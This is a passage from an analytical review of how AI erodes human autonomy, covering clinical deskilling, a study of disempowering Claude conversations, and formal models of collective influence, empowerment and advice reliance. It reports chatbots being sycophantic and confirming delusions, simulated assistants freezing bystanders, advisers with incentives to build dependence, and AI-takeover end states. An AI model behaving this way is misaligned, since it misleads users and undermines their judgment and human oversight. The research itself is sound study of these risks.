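Even if a good removal test found that doctors had become worse at spotting adenomas without AI, some researchers would not count that as a loss of autonomy. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call it "skill reallocation", because a doctor who leaves the spotting to AI can concentrate on seeing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to keep the skills they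 need when AI is missing or wrong. The programmer in the first section who codes less well alone but produces better software with AI is in a similar position.

Arithmetic supports this view when the tool works well. Imagine that doctors found adenomas in 28% of examinations before AI, find them in 33% with it, and would now find them in 22% without it. If the AI is unavailable for a share $p$ of examinations, patients still do better overall as long as

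$$5(1-p) > 6p$$

which holds until the AI is missing about 45% of the time. But the AI must actually improve results. With the Polish figures, detection was lower with AI than it had been before, so no level of reliability would produce a gain.

The opposing view is that a hospital needs skilled doctors to be able to stop using the AI. If the supplier doubles its price, the hospital can only fall back on doctors who now find adenomas in 22% of examinations without AI, down from 28%. This weakens its bargaining position even if the AI never fails. Emerson would say that the hospital has become more dependent on the supplier. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) makes the related argument that deskilling through AI threatens autonomy because people come to rely on a technology and then lose the skills they had before it. Patients who would rather have a doctor work without AI also have a worse option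 than before, though they had no part in the decision to adopt it.

A user may also need the old skill to tell whether the tool is reliable. An engineer who cannot debug has trouble noticing that her AI assistant's code got worse after an update. Unless someone else is checking the tool, this weakens the claim that a lost skill doesn't matter when the tool is good.

AI can improve a hospital's results while reducing its exit options, so both sides can be right about the same hospital. How much the lost skill matters depends on factors that differ between services. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) points to how likely the AI is to fail and for how long, how urgent the task is, and whether the skill has value in itself. The table adds other factors.

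| Fact to establish | The loss matters less if | The loss matters more if |
|---|---|---|
| Length of failures | The task can wait, like a routine colonoscopy | It cannot, like repairing an ambulance dispatch system |
| Time to relearn | A few days' practice restores the skill | It takes years, or nobody is left to teach it |
| Other people | Colleagues or a nearby clinic have kept the skill | Everyone has used the same tool |
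| Other suppliers | An independent tool can replace the first | One company supplies everyone |
| Checking | Outsiders test the tool regularly | Only a skilled user would notice its mistakes |
| The person's own values | She saw the task as a chore | Doing it well was why she chose the work |

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods with the AI switched off. These periods would give doctors practice and repeatedly test their skill without AI, but they would also put some patients at risk. In the American trial, adenoma detection rose by about 5 percentage points more in hospitals with AI than in the others. If switching the AI off reversed that gain, doctors would miss adenomas in about five more of every 100 patients they examined during those periods.

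## Advice: signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million chatbot conversations

A removal test works best on tasks with a right answer, such as spotting an adenoma or adding fractions. People also ask chatbots for advice on questions without a right answer, such as whether to leave a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find out how often such advice might weaken people's own judgment. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

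### What counts as disempowerment

By their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgments are not authentically her own;
- her actions are out of line with her values.

A conversation is disempowering if it moves the user in any of these directions. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead him to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. He might know the facts but give in to subtle pressure to put economic needs first. Or he might value the forest but, short of time, let the AI draft a public comment that misstates his position. In the last case he could still have written the comment himself, so he has lost no ability.

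This definition mostly covers what Prunkl calls authenticity and leaves out most of practical autonomy. "Situational" means within whatever circumstances a person faces, so a prisoner who understands his position and acts on his own values is not disempowered in this sense, though he can do very little. Greta, the invented blind rider with no good alternative to robotaxis, would not count either. Losing a skill matters only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by her own values. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars and using GPS instead would therefore not count as disempowerment in this study.

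### Potential and actual disempowerment

Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the study mainly measures disempowerment potential. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how a patient understands her own health. The doctor therefore has the potential to disempower the patient, but the patient is actually disempowered only if the doctor acts against what she considers her own interest.

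The researchers rated each kind of potential on a four-point scale. The table leaves out the lowest level, "none".

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | AI lets a minor error pass | AI validates a questionable belief | AI confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgments | User occasionally asks what is right | User regularly lets the AI decide who is right | User systematically hands over moral judgment |
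| Actions | User asks for direction on small decisions | User delegates some significant decisions | User delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it for daily life, and vulnerability, such as being in an acute crisis.

### How the study rated conversations

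The analysis had four steps:

1. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.
2. A small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as plain coding help, and those in which the user meant harm. This left 110,233, or 7.35%.
3. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations on all seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret.
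4. The model described the behaviour in each flagged conversation, and software grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. The researchers read these summaries instead of people's conversations.

To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on the same seven scales. Opus matched 74% of the person's 350 ratings and came within one level on 96%. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the small model wrongly discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

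This check is too small to establish how often severe cases occur. Opus found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1,140 conversations, roughly 1% of those it read. If it gave that rating wrongly to just 0.5% of the conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check on 50 conversations would probably miss an error rate that low. Claude models were also rating conversations with other Claude models, so they may share blind spots, for example about flattery. Sharma and colleagues say their results show broad patterns, not precise estimates.

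### How common the signs were

The next table gives the rates that Anthropic published in its summary of the study.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

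Each kind of severe disempowerment potential occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Between 0.8 and 1.4 in a thousand had at least one kind, depending on how often the kinds occurred together.

The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. It was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. (Anthropic's description of the same chart gives somewhat higher figures for the first three topics, of 9.5%, 5.6% and 6.2%.) Software came up in about 40% of all conversations, so the overall average is a poor estimate for someone who mostly asks about her relationship.

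Claude seldom made things up in the conversations that could distort users' beliefs. More often it agreed too readily, for example by treating coincidences as proof that someone was spying on the user. In conversations that could distort users' actions, it typically wrote complete messages for them to send, sometimes telling them how many hours to wait before replying to a romantic interest. Users usually asked for this help and accepted it with little resistance.

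Signs of actual disempowerment were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720), users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In 0.018% (about 270), they had acted against their own values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, writing "it wasn't me". The study found no actual cases of distorted value judgments. These figures may be too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. They may also be too high, because the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check the ratings against.

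### From conversations to people

Small rates can produce large numbers. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day and the same rates as Claude, Sharma and colleagues estimate the daily number with severe potential to distort beliefs as

$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00076 = 76{,}000$$

The same assumptions give about 300,000 conversations a day with severely vulnerable users. The researchers expect rates to differ between companies, so these estimates may not hold for any actual chatbot of that size. If half of the severe ratings were wrong, the estimate of 76,000 would fall to 38,000.

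The calculation also does not show how many people are affected. At 76,000 a day, there would be about 28 million such conversations a year, which could come from 28 million people who each had one or from 280,000 who each had 100. A hundred bad answers threaten someone's autonomy much more than one does, but the study rated each conversation separately, so its results cannot distinguish between these cases.

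### The rise from 2024 to 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The timing of the increase roughly matches the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But a change caused only by the new models should have appeared at once, and the increase took several months. A shift towards personal topics explains at most part of the increase, because rates also rose within the riskiest topics. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings.

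Better software could also have raised the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 20 have disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about broken code. If a better model reduces the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 800 and the share rises from 2% to 2.5%. The data do not show how much each of these changes contributed.

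### Why approval is a misleading signal

Across the whole period, 79.8% of users' ratings were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether that potential concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions.

The baseline for this comparison was the average of all rated conversations, and no user compared two answers to the same question. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes the result as users preferring such conversations to a "baseline helpful assistant", which sounds like an experiment with two chatbots.

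Timing may explain part of the difference. The share of positive ratings rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, while flagged conversations were also becoming more common. If flagged conversations were twice as common from June 2025 onwards, and users liked them exactly as much as other conversations in the same month, their average approval would still be about 80.7%, nearly a point above the overall figure. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic, but they compared flagged conversations with one average for the whole period. A month-by-month comparison would remove this problem.

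Among conversations with signs of actual disempowerment, ratings were below average where people had acted against their values or adopted value judgments that were not their own. This is partly true by definition, since regret was one of the signs the classifier looked for. But people who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

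User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of autonomy, even if the approval gap turns out to be small. Users can report only the harm they have noticed, and they usually rate an answer before they have experienced its consequences.

Users' ratings also matter for training, because companies use people's preferences to improve their models, often through a preference model, a program that learns which answers people like and scores new ones. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's on 360 invented conversations, with 32 possible answers to the last message in each. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the share of disempowering answers much. This preference model did not discourage such answers, but it also did not favour them as strongly as users' ratings might suggest.

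### People who want someone else to decide

A more favourable explanation for the high ratings is that people sometimes want to defer. Sharma and colleagues accept this possibility and do not treat deference as disempowerment in itself. Anthropic's summary likewise describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their judgment.

In one of the invented conversations, a user has a report due at five o'clock, has not eaten and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds doable. The study classes the first answer as disempowering, but the preference model scored it much higher. A tired person might reasonably prefer the first answer because it gives the same advice in fewer words.

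For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Most felt more capable because of AI, and these gains often mattered more to them than its mistakes. Ten hours before one business owner was due to meet investors, her chatbot failed to produce a presentation it had promised. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her to recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. If she is right, the chatbot helped her use an exit option that mattered far more than the presentation.

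These are people's own accounts, and the study recruited only daily users, so it missed anyone who had tried a chatbot and given up. Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work at Google, warn that people who feel more capable may not have gained lasting ability.

*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), however, argues that "surface consent" is not evidence of autonomy, because a warm and repeated recommendation can come to feel like the user's own idea. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) adds that having the final say over whether to use an AI's work does not by itself give someone control over what the AI does. Neither argument shows how often people who defer would later object.

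To find out, researchers would have to talk to the people involved. Suppose the warehouse worker asks a chatbot to write a message refusing her sister a loan, and sends it unchanged. If she had already decided to refuse, she has only saved some effort. But if she would have lent the money after a night's sleep, she has acted against her own values. The transcript could be identical in both cases. A researcher could ask her what she wanted before she saw the advice, and a month later ask whether she stood by the message.

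### What happens outside the conversation

*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes about subjects such as health, careers or relationships, and later reported following its advice. In another experiment, people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly, so they were not following it blindly. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, including the one with 20-minute conversations, that found no lasting benefit to wellbeing.

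Transcripts can also contain clues about people's alternatives to the AI. In conversations with moderate or severe dependence on the AI, about a quarter of users seemed to have no working human support, and most had some support with gaps. But the researchers could see only what users chose to mention, so they may have missed friends who never came up.

A second Anthropic study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), examined conversations from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% of users wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. Only 22% of them mentioned another source of support, such as family or a professional. Some said they were using AI because they could not get or afford a professional. For them the chatbot may be both a gain and their only option, as robotaxis are for Greta. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts cannot show whom people would otherwise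 have asked or whether Claude changed their minds, a limit the first study shares.

The second study also makes one of Sharma and colleagues' signs harder to interpret. On their scale, they generally treat pushback as a sign that a user is keeping her own judgment. But Claude was sycophantic (too ready to agree or praise) in 18% of guidance conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. A user who argues with the chatbot may therefore be defending her own view against bad advice, or pressing it to drop good advice that she dislikes.

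Researchers can also start from people known to have suffered harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. An AI model labelled the messages and agreed with human reviewers almost as well as the reviewers agreed with one another. The model found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Complete histories show how a delusion develops over weeks, which single conversations from Claude cannot. But many of the 19 came through a support group, so the study does not show how common such cases are. It also had no comparison group, and sycophancy may be frequent in harmless conversations too.

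### Monitoring transcripts over time

Nobody appears to have repeated the main study on another company's chatbot. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) compares the study's categories with separately developed goals for teaching people about AI, but does not test the study's rates. Outsiders could test them, because Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions. They could use the public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws on. These conversations are too old to represent current chatbots, but they could show whether the method gives stable results. Using another company's model as the rater would also show whether Claude had missed faults in Claude models.

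Only the companies have the data for current chatbots. They could rate a random sample of ordinary conversations every month and keep the scores after deleting the text. This would avoid relying on users who leave ratings, but for the monthly scores to be comparable, the rating model and instructions would have to stay the same. Counting affected users as well as conversations would show whether many people each get one bad answer or a few return every day. A sample of users could also agree to interviews about what they did with the advice and whom else they could have asked.

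## Collective influence: formal models of who decides

The study of Claude conversations looked for situational disempowerment in one conversation at a time. People can also lose influence as a group, even when each person benefits from a service.

Imagine a town where 1,000 people take the bus. The company cancels the last evening service, and 300 of them complain to the council and get it back. Some years later, when most of the passengers let an AI assistant plan their trips, the company cancels the service again. Each assistant books a shared taxi, and everyone gets home at the usual time, so hardly anyone complains and the bus doesn't return. Every passenger might truthfully say in a survey that the assistant has made life easier. But as a group they have stopped complaining, which is a form of what Hirschman called voice, and the company can make its next cut more easily.

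Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model a similar loss of shared knowledge. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, has to understand shares and bonds as well as her own tolerance for risk. Studying teaches her about both, and some of the general knowledge she gains reaches other people. Personal recommendations from an AI system let her decide better with less study, so it makes sense for her to use them, but she then adds less to what everyone else knows. If the AI is accurate enough and people readily cut back on study, general knowledge eventually falls to zero. More accurate advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, whereas better ways of pooling human knowledge always help.

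The model shows that such a collapse is possible, but it does not show how accurate a real system would have to be to cause one. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence for an early step in the process: activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI.

Experiments that randomly assign AI to individuals could miss this kind of loss. If people with and without AI rely on the same websites and those websites decline, both groups suffer and the difference between them may not change. To detect it, researchers would have to assign AI to whole towns or professions, or follow the shared resource over time.

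### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the best-known argument about collective loss. It describes a gradual process that requires neither deliberate misuse nor a system that suddenly seizes power, which are the focus of most discussions of catastrophic AI risk.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and create things. If AI does more of this, institutions have less reason to serve people. Competition pushes them to replace people with AI, since a company that keeps its human staff may lose to one that doesn't. Losing influence in one area can also speed up its loss in another. For instance, companies that profit from AI can lobby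 for favourable laws, and AI-generated media can influence what voters think of those laws. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control of the institutions they depend on, and that this might even lead to human extinction.

In Emerson's terms, people lose power over an employer or a government as it finds substitutes for them and depends on them less.

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for three areas. The last column gives reasons for caution.

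| Area | Proposed indicators | How they could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers' share of national income; share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending without human supervision; division of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Workers' share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and people may also own shares in AI companies |
| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by AI; how common and deep relationships with AI are; changes in how culture spreads | A person may have decided what the AI should make |
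| Politics | Complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can understand them; AI's role in courts, policy and propaganda; how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes | Laws can be complex without any help from AI |

Statistical offices already publish workers' share of income, but none appears to count company decisions made by AI. Most of the indicators also measure how much AI does, not how much influence people have lost. For example, a council might use AI to draft every document and still change its plans whenever residents object. The last political indicator comes closest to capturing lost influence, but it is hard to measure because researchers would need to know what voters wanted and whether the government would have done it anyway.

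A group can lose relative power without its members becoming worse off. Aristocrats lost influence during the industrial revolution, but many of them still lived well, and other people gained. The comparison is less reassuring if people lose the ability to protect what they have. A resident who has little say over the bus service but can always get home is much better off than one who has no say and can't get a ride.

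### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, try to measure influence more directly in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

A coalition, or group of participants, is decisive if its agreement settles the outcome, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. On a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three or more members form a decisive coalition, but only coalitions of exactly three are minimal.

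Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle which choices;
- the size of the minimal coalitions;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, such as how many of their members are people.

They also describe three ways in which people can lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. In agenda control, people still decide, but AI shapes which options they can choose from.

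A hypothetical committee illustrates what the metrics detect. Its five members allocate a town's bus routes, always by majority vote, so it has $\binom{5}{3} = 10$ minimal coalitions. The table compares this committee with four modified versions of it.

| Committee | Decisive coalitions | Minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions with only people | Minimal coalitions with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
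| Five people | 16 | 10, of 3 members each | 10 | 0 |
| Three people (two seats abolished) | 4 | 3, of 2 members each | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 16 | 10, of 3 members each | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 16 | 10, of 3 members each | 0 | 1 |
| Five people, with AI choosing the options | 16 | 10, of 3 members each | 10 | 0 |

Abolishing two seats makes the minimal coalitions smaller, but they are still all human. Giving two seats to AI systems instead keeps the coalitions at three members but changes who can be in them. The three remaining people can then win without an AI vote only if they all agree. With three AI seats, the AI systems can decide without any human support.

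Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for important decisions. Requiring every decisive coalition to include at least one person would allow the committee with two AI members but not the one with three. The two AI members could still outvote two of the three people if the third voted with them.

None of the figures changes in the last row, although this could be the largest loss. Suppose the town can afford one new route, and four of the five members would choose the hospital over anywhere else. The AI system offers them only the airport and a shopping centre, so they vote freely but cannot choose the hospital, and the airport wins by three votes to two.

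The metrics can detect this if researchers define decisiveness over every route the town could afford, not just those on the list. Three members can now get the hospital route only if the AI system lists it, so each minimal coalition for that choice has four participants instead of three, and one of them is always the AI. Reporting the size of these coalitions without saying who is in them would be misleading, because the increase could look like broader participation.

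Human planners also draw up shortlists, so replacing a planner with AI is not automatically a loss. It matters whether committee members can find out what the list omits and add to it. A council could test this by occasionally asking a separate team to prepare its own list and comparing the two.

### The end state and its limits

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close a decision-making process is to this state. But a human dictator would also fit the description, and so would five people who must all agree on every choice, because all five form the only decisive coalition. The end state is therefore a sign of AI control only if the coalition consists of AI systems.

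The model needs a separate argument for why people couldn't recover from such a state. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly. The second reason can be tested in advance, and the formal report recommends that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making.

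Counting votes can be misleading when several AI members are in effect one decision-maker. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that a few models may in effect come to make decisions that millions of people used to make separately. If the two AI systems on the bus committee run the same model and always vote together, they win whenever at least one of the three people votes with them. If every combination of votes is equally likely, each person's vote would then decide the outcome 25% of the time, compared with 37.5% on the original committee.

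AI can also influence the people who vote. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experts in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and make a policy recommendation. For each of four decisions in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

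If five committee members each followed the same adviser 86% of the time, independently of one another, its preferred option would win with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.86)^k(0.14)^{5-k} \approx 0.98$$

Here $k$ is the number of members who vote for the adviser's option. The adviser would settle 98% of votes without having a seat, while the metrics showed an entirely human committee. The 98% figure is probably too high for real committees, whose members argue with one another and often arrive with firm opinions. The experts were also choosing between two reasonable options, so the trial doesn't show that they would have followed bad advice as readily.

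Researchers could calculate the simplest version of the metrics from a public committee's rules, membership and votes. Measuring agenda control would also require a record of the options that never reached the members, and measuring influence over the members would require an experiment like the one with the experts. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI handles. A falling override rate could mean that people have stopped checking or that the AI has improved. In June 2026 RAND was still developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making.

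The metrics are also of little use for services whose users never had a vote. A ride company might use AI to replace the managers who set its fares, and human participation would fall to zero. Its passengers were not part of any decisive coalition before the change, so they may lose little. A monitor should therefore count users separately from the people who run the service.

### Empowerment as information

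Researchers in robotics and machine learning use a narrower measure of influence, called empowerment, which captures how far a person's actions affect what happens next. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, define it as

$$E_i^H(s;\pi_A) = I\left(A^i_{0:H-1};\, S_H \mid S_0=s\right)$$

Here $i$ is the person, $s$ is the starting situation ($S_0$), and $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation. $A^i_{0:H-1}$ is the person's next $H$ actions, and $S_H$ is the situation after $H$ steps. $I$ is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later situation.

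For example, a resident chooses among four buses that go to four different places, and takes each equally often. Her choice determines where she ends up, so her empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the company reroutes the buses so that two go to the market and two to the station, her empowerment falls to 1 bit. If all four go to the station, it falls to zero, because her choice makes no difference.

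Empowerment has some of the same problems as counting options. Four stops on the same street would also give a resident 2 bits, whether or not she wants to go to any of them. The version Yang and colleagues use also depends on what people actually do, so a resident who always chose the market bus would score zero even with all four places available. The original definition of empowerment avoids this by taking the highest score she could get under any pattern of choices, which makes it closer to a measure of capability than of functioning.

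### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang and colleagues simulated an assistant helping one person, the user, while another person, the bystander, moved around the same small grid. Walls and boxes blocked the way, and the assistant could move the boxes. To measure the effect on the bystander, they added up the bystander's empowerment over time:

$$J_B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t E_B^H(S_t;\pi)\right], \qquad D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi_A)$$

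The subscript $B$ stands for the bystander, $t$ counts time steps and $S_t$ is the situation at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the ways events could unfold. $J_B(\pi)$ is the bystander's total when the assistant follows policy $\pi$. Under the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the assistant acts at random. If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander compared with the random one.

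The researchers tested 100 random layouts for each set of abilities and trained assistants with two different aims. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and pursue the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
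| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants aimed to harm anyone, but some blocked the bystander's destination and stayed there. The assistant that pursued the user's goal often froze the bystander, possibly because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. An assistant's aim mattered most when the assistant was most powerful, so greater ability did not always mean greater harm.

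The random assistant is an awkward baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moved the box blocking the way. A random assistant would sometimes move it by accident, so the comparison shows disempowerment even though the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant. The definition also counts any fall in empowerment, however small, so random errors in the estimates could produce rates near 50%, though they could not easily explain the 96%.

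Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the combined empowerment of both people. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. How much each person's freedom counts doesn't follow from the mathematics, so the assistant's designer has to decide it.

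Similar conflicts could arise wherever people compete for something scarce. Yang and colleagues describe a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving meeting rooms and leaves the rest of the team with few times to meet. A clinic's patients could have the same problem if some of them used assistants that took every cancelled appointment within seconds. A survey of those users would show only gains because it would leave out the patients who missed those appointments.

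To calculate empowerment for the clinic's other patients, researchers would need data on what each person could try and what would result, including attempts they rarely make. A simpler measure is how many suitable appointments a patient without an assistant can book within a week. The clinic could keep cancelled appointments out of automated booking on randomly chosen days and compare that number with the number on other days. Yang and colleagues' evidence comes entirely from simulations, and nobody appears to have measured bystanders' empowerment in a real service.

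### An index for advice

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models a person whose adviser can only talk to her. She is always free to ignore it, but over time she may stop doing so. In one example, a driver stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and after a year can no longer reconstruct the route alone.

In the model, her circumstances change according to

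$$\Pr(x_{t+1}=y)=\varepsilon_t\,D(y\mid x_t,m_t)+(1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0(y\mid x_t)$$

and her reliance on the adviser according to

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is her situation in round $t$, $m_t is the adviser's message, and $\Pr(x_{t+1}=y)$ is the probability that her next situation is $y$. The influence coefficient $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. $T_0$ gives the probabilities of what happens next if she acts as she would have anyway, and $D$ gives them if she follows the advice. In the second equation, $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly a message builds reliance, and $\delta$ is how quickly reliance fades.

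The disempowerment index is

$$\text{Dis}_t=V^{\text{alone}}(x_0)-\mathbb{E}[V_t^{\text{beh}}]$$

$V^{\text{alone}}(x_0)$ is the most she could have achieved from her starting situation $x_0$ without the adviser. $V_t^{\text{beh}}$ is what she can achieve from round $t$ onwards with her actual adviser. Both totals give less weight to later results and use the values she held at the start. $\mathbb{E}$ is again the average. A positive index means she is worse off than she could have been alone.

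Oberman splits the index into three parts:

$$\text{Dis}_t=L_{\text{disp}}+L_{\text{chan}}-\mathbb{E}[\text{Ben}_t]$$

The displacement term $L_{\text{disp}}$ is the loss from changes in her circumstances. The channel term $L_{\text{chan}}$ is what she could lose if the adviser gave the worst possible advice and she followed it as often as she does now. The benevolence credit $\text{Ben}_t$ is how much better she does with the real adviser than in that worst case.

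The warehouse worker, who has sold her bicycle on the assistant's advice, can illustrate the calculation. For simplicity, it uses the number of trips out of 100 on which she arrives on time.

| Situation | Trips on time |
|---|---|
| Alone, before she used the assistant | 80 |
| Alone, in her present circumstances | 70 |
| With the worst possible advice | 50 |
| With the assistant she has | 90 |

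The displacement term is 10, the channel term is 20 and the benevolence credit is 40, so the index is $10+20-40=-10$. The negative value indicates a gain, and she does arrive on time more often. But if a new owner changed the assistant to favour its own taxis, she could be sure of only 50 punctual trips. The three parts should therefore be published separately.

The worst case assumes she would keep following the same share of the advice, however bad it became. Real people might notice after a few missed shifts. On the other hand, the index leaves out lost skills, so the figure of 70 assumes she can still plan a journey as well as before.

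### Reliance that grows with use

An adviser has an incentive to encourage reliance if its reward depends on users' approval and people who rely on it approve more readily. Oberman gives a deliberately simple example in which a person would always choose a hard task she values, but the adviser steers her to an easier one. In each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that builds reliance. If it discounts future approval by 5% per round, building reliance increases its total discounted reward in a session of 16 rounds but not in any shorter one.

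With no limit on the session, it pays to go on building reliance until the influence coefficient reaches about

$$1-\frac{c\,(1-\gamma)}{\alpha\,\eta\,\gamma}=1-\frac{0.1\times0.05}{1\times0.01\times0.95}\approx0.47$$

Here $c$ is the approval the adviser gives up to build reliance in one round, $\alpha$ is how much approval rises with reliance, $\eta$ is the effect of one such message and $\gamma$ is the 95% weight. In this example, reliance starts at zero and doesn't fade. The adviser needs 64 of these messages to get there, and by then the person does the task she values only about 53% of the time.

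A test at launch would find no reliance, so a monitor has to repeat its measurements. An enforced cap on influence limits the channel term, and a short enough session removes the incentive to build reliance. Neither reverses past changes, such as the sale of the bicycle. The numbers are illustrative, and Oberman does not test the model on real users.

The trial with the experts gives a rough estimate of $\varepsilon$. If people follow the advice with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise do what they would have done anyway, reversing the advice should change their choice with probability $\varepsilon$. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that the agent's lean changed the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points, which suggests a value of about 0.72. But the agent also gave reasons, and an expert persuaded by good reasons is still using her own judgment. The model leaves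 out that kind of influence, and the trial was too short to show whether people's reliance grew.

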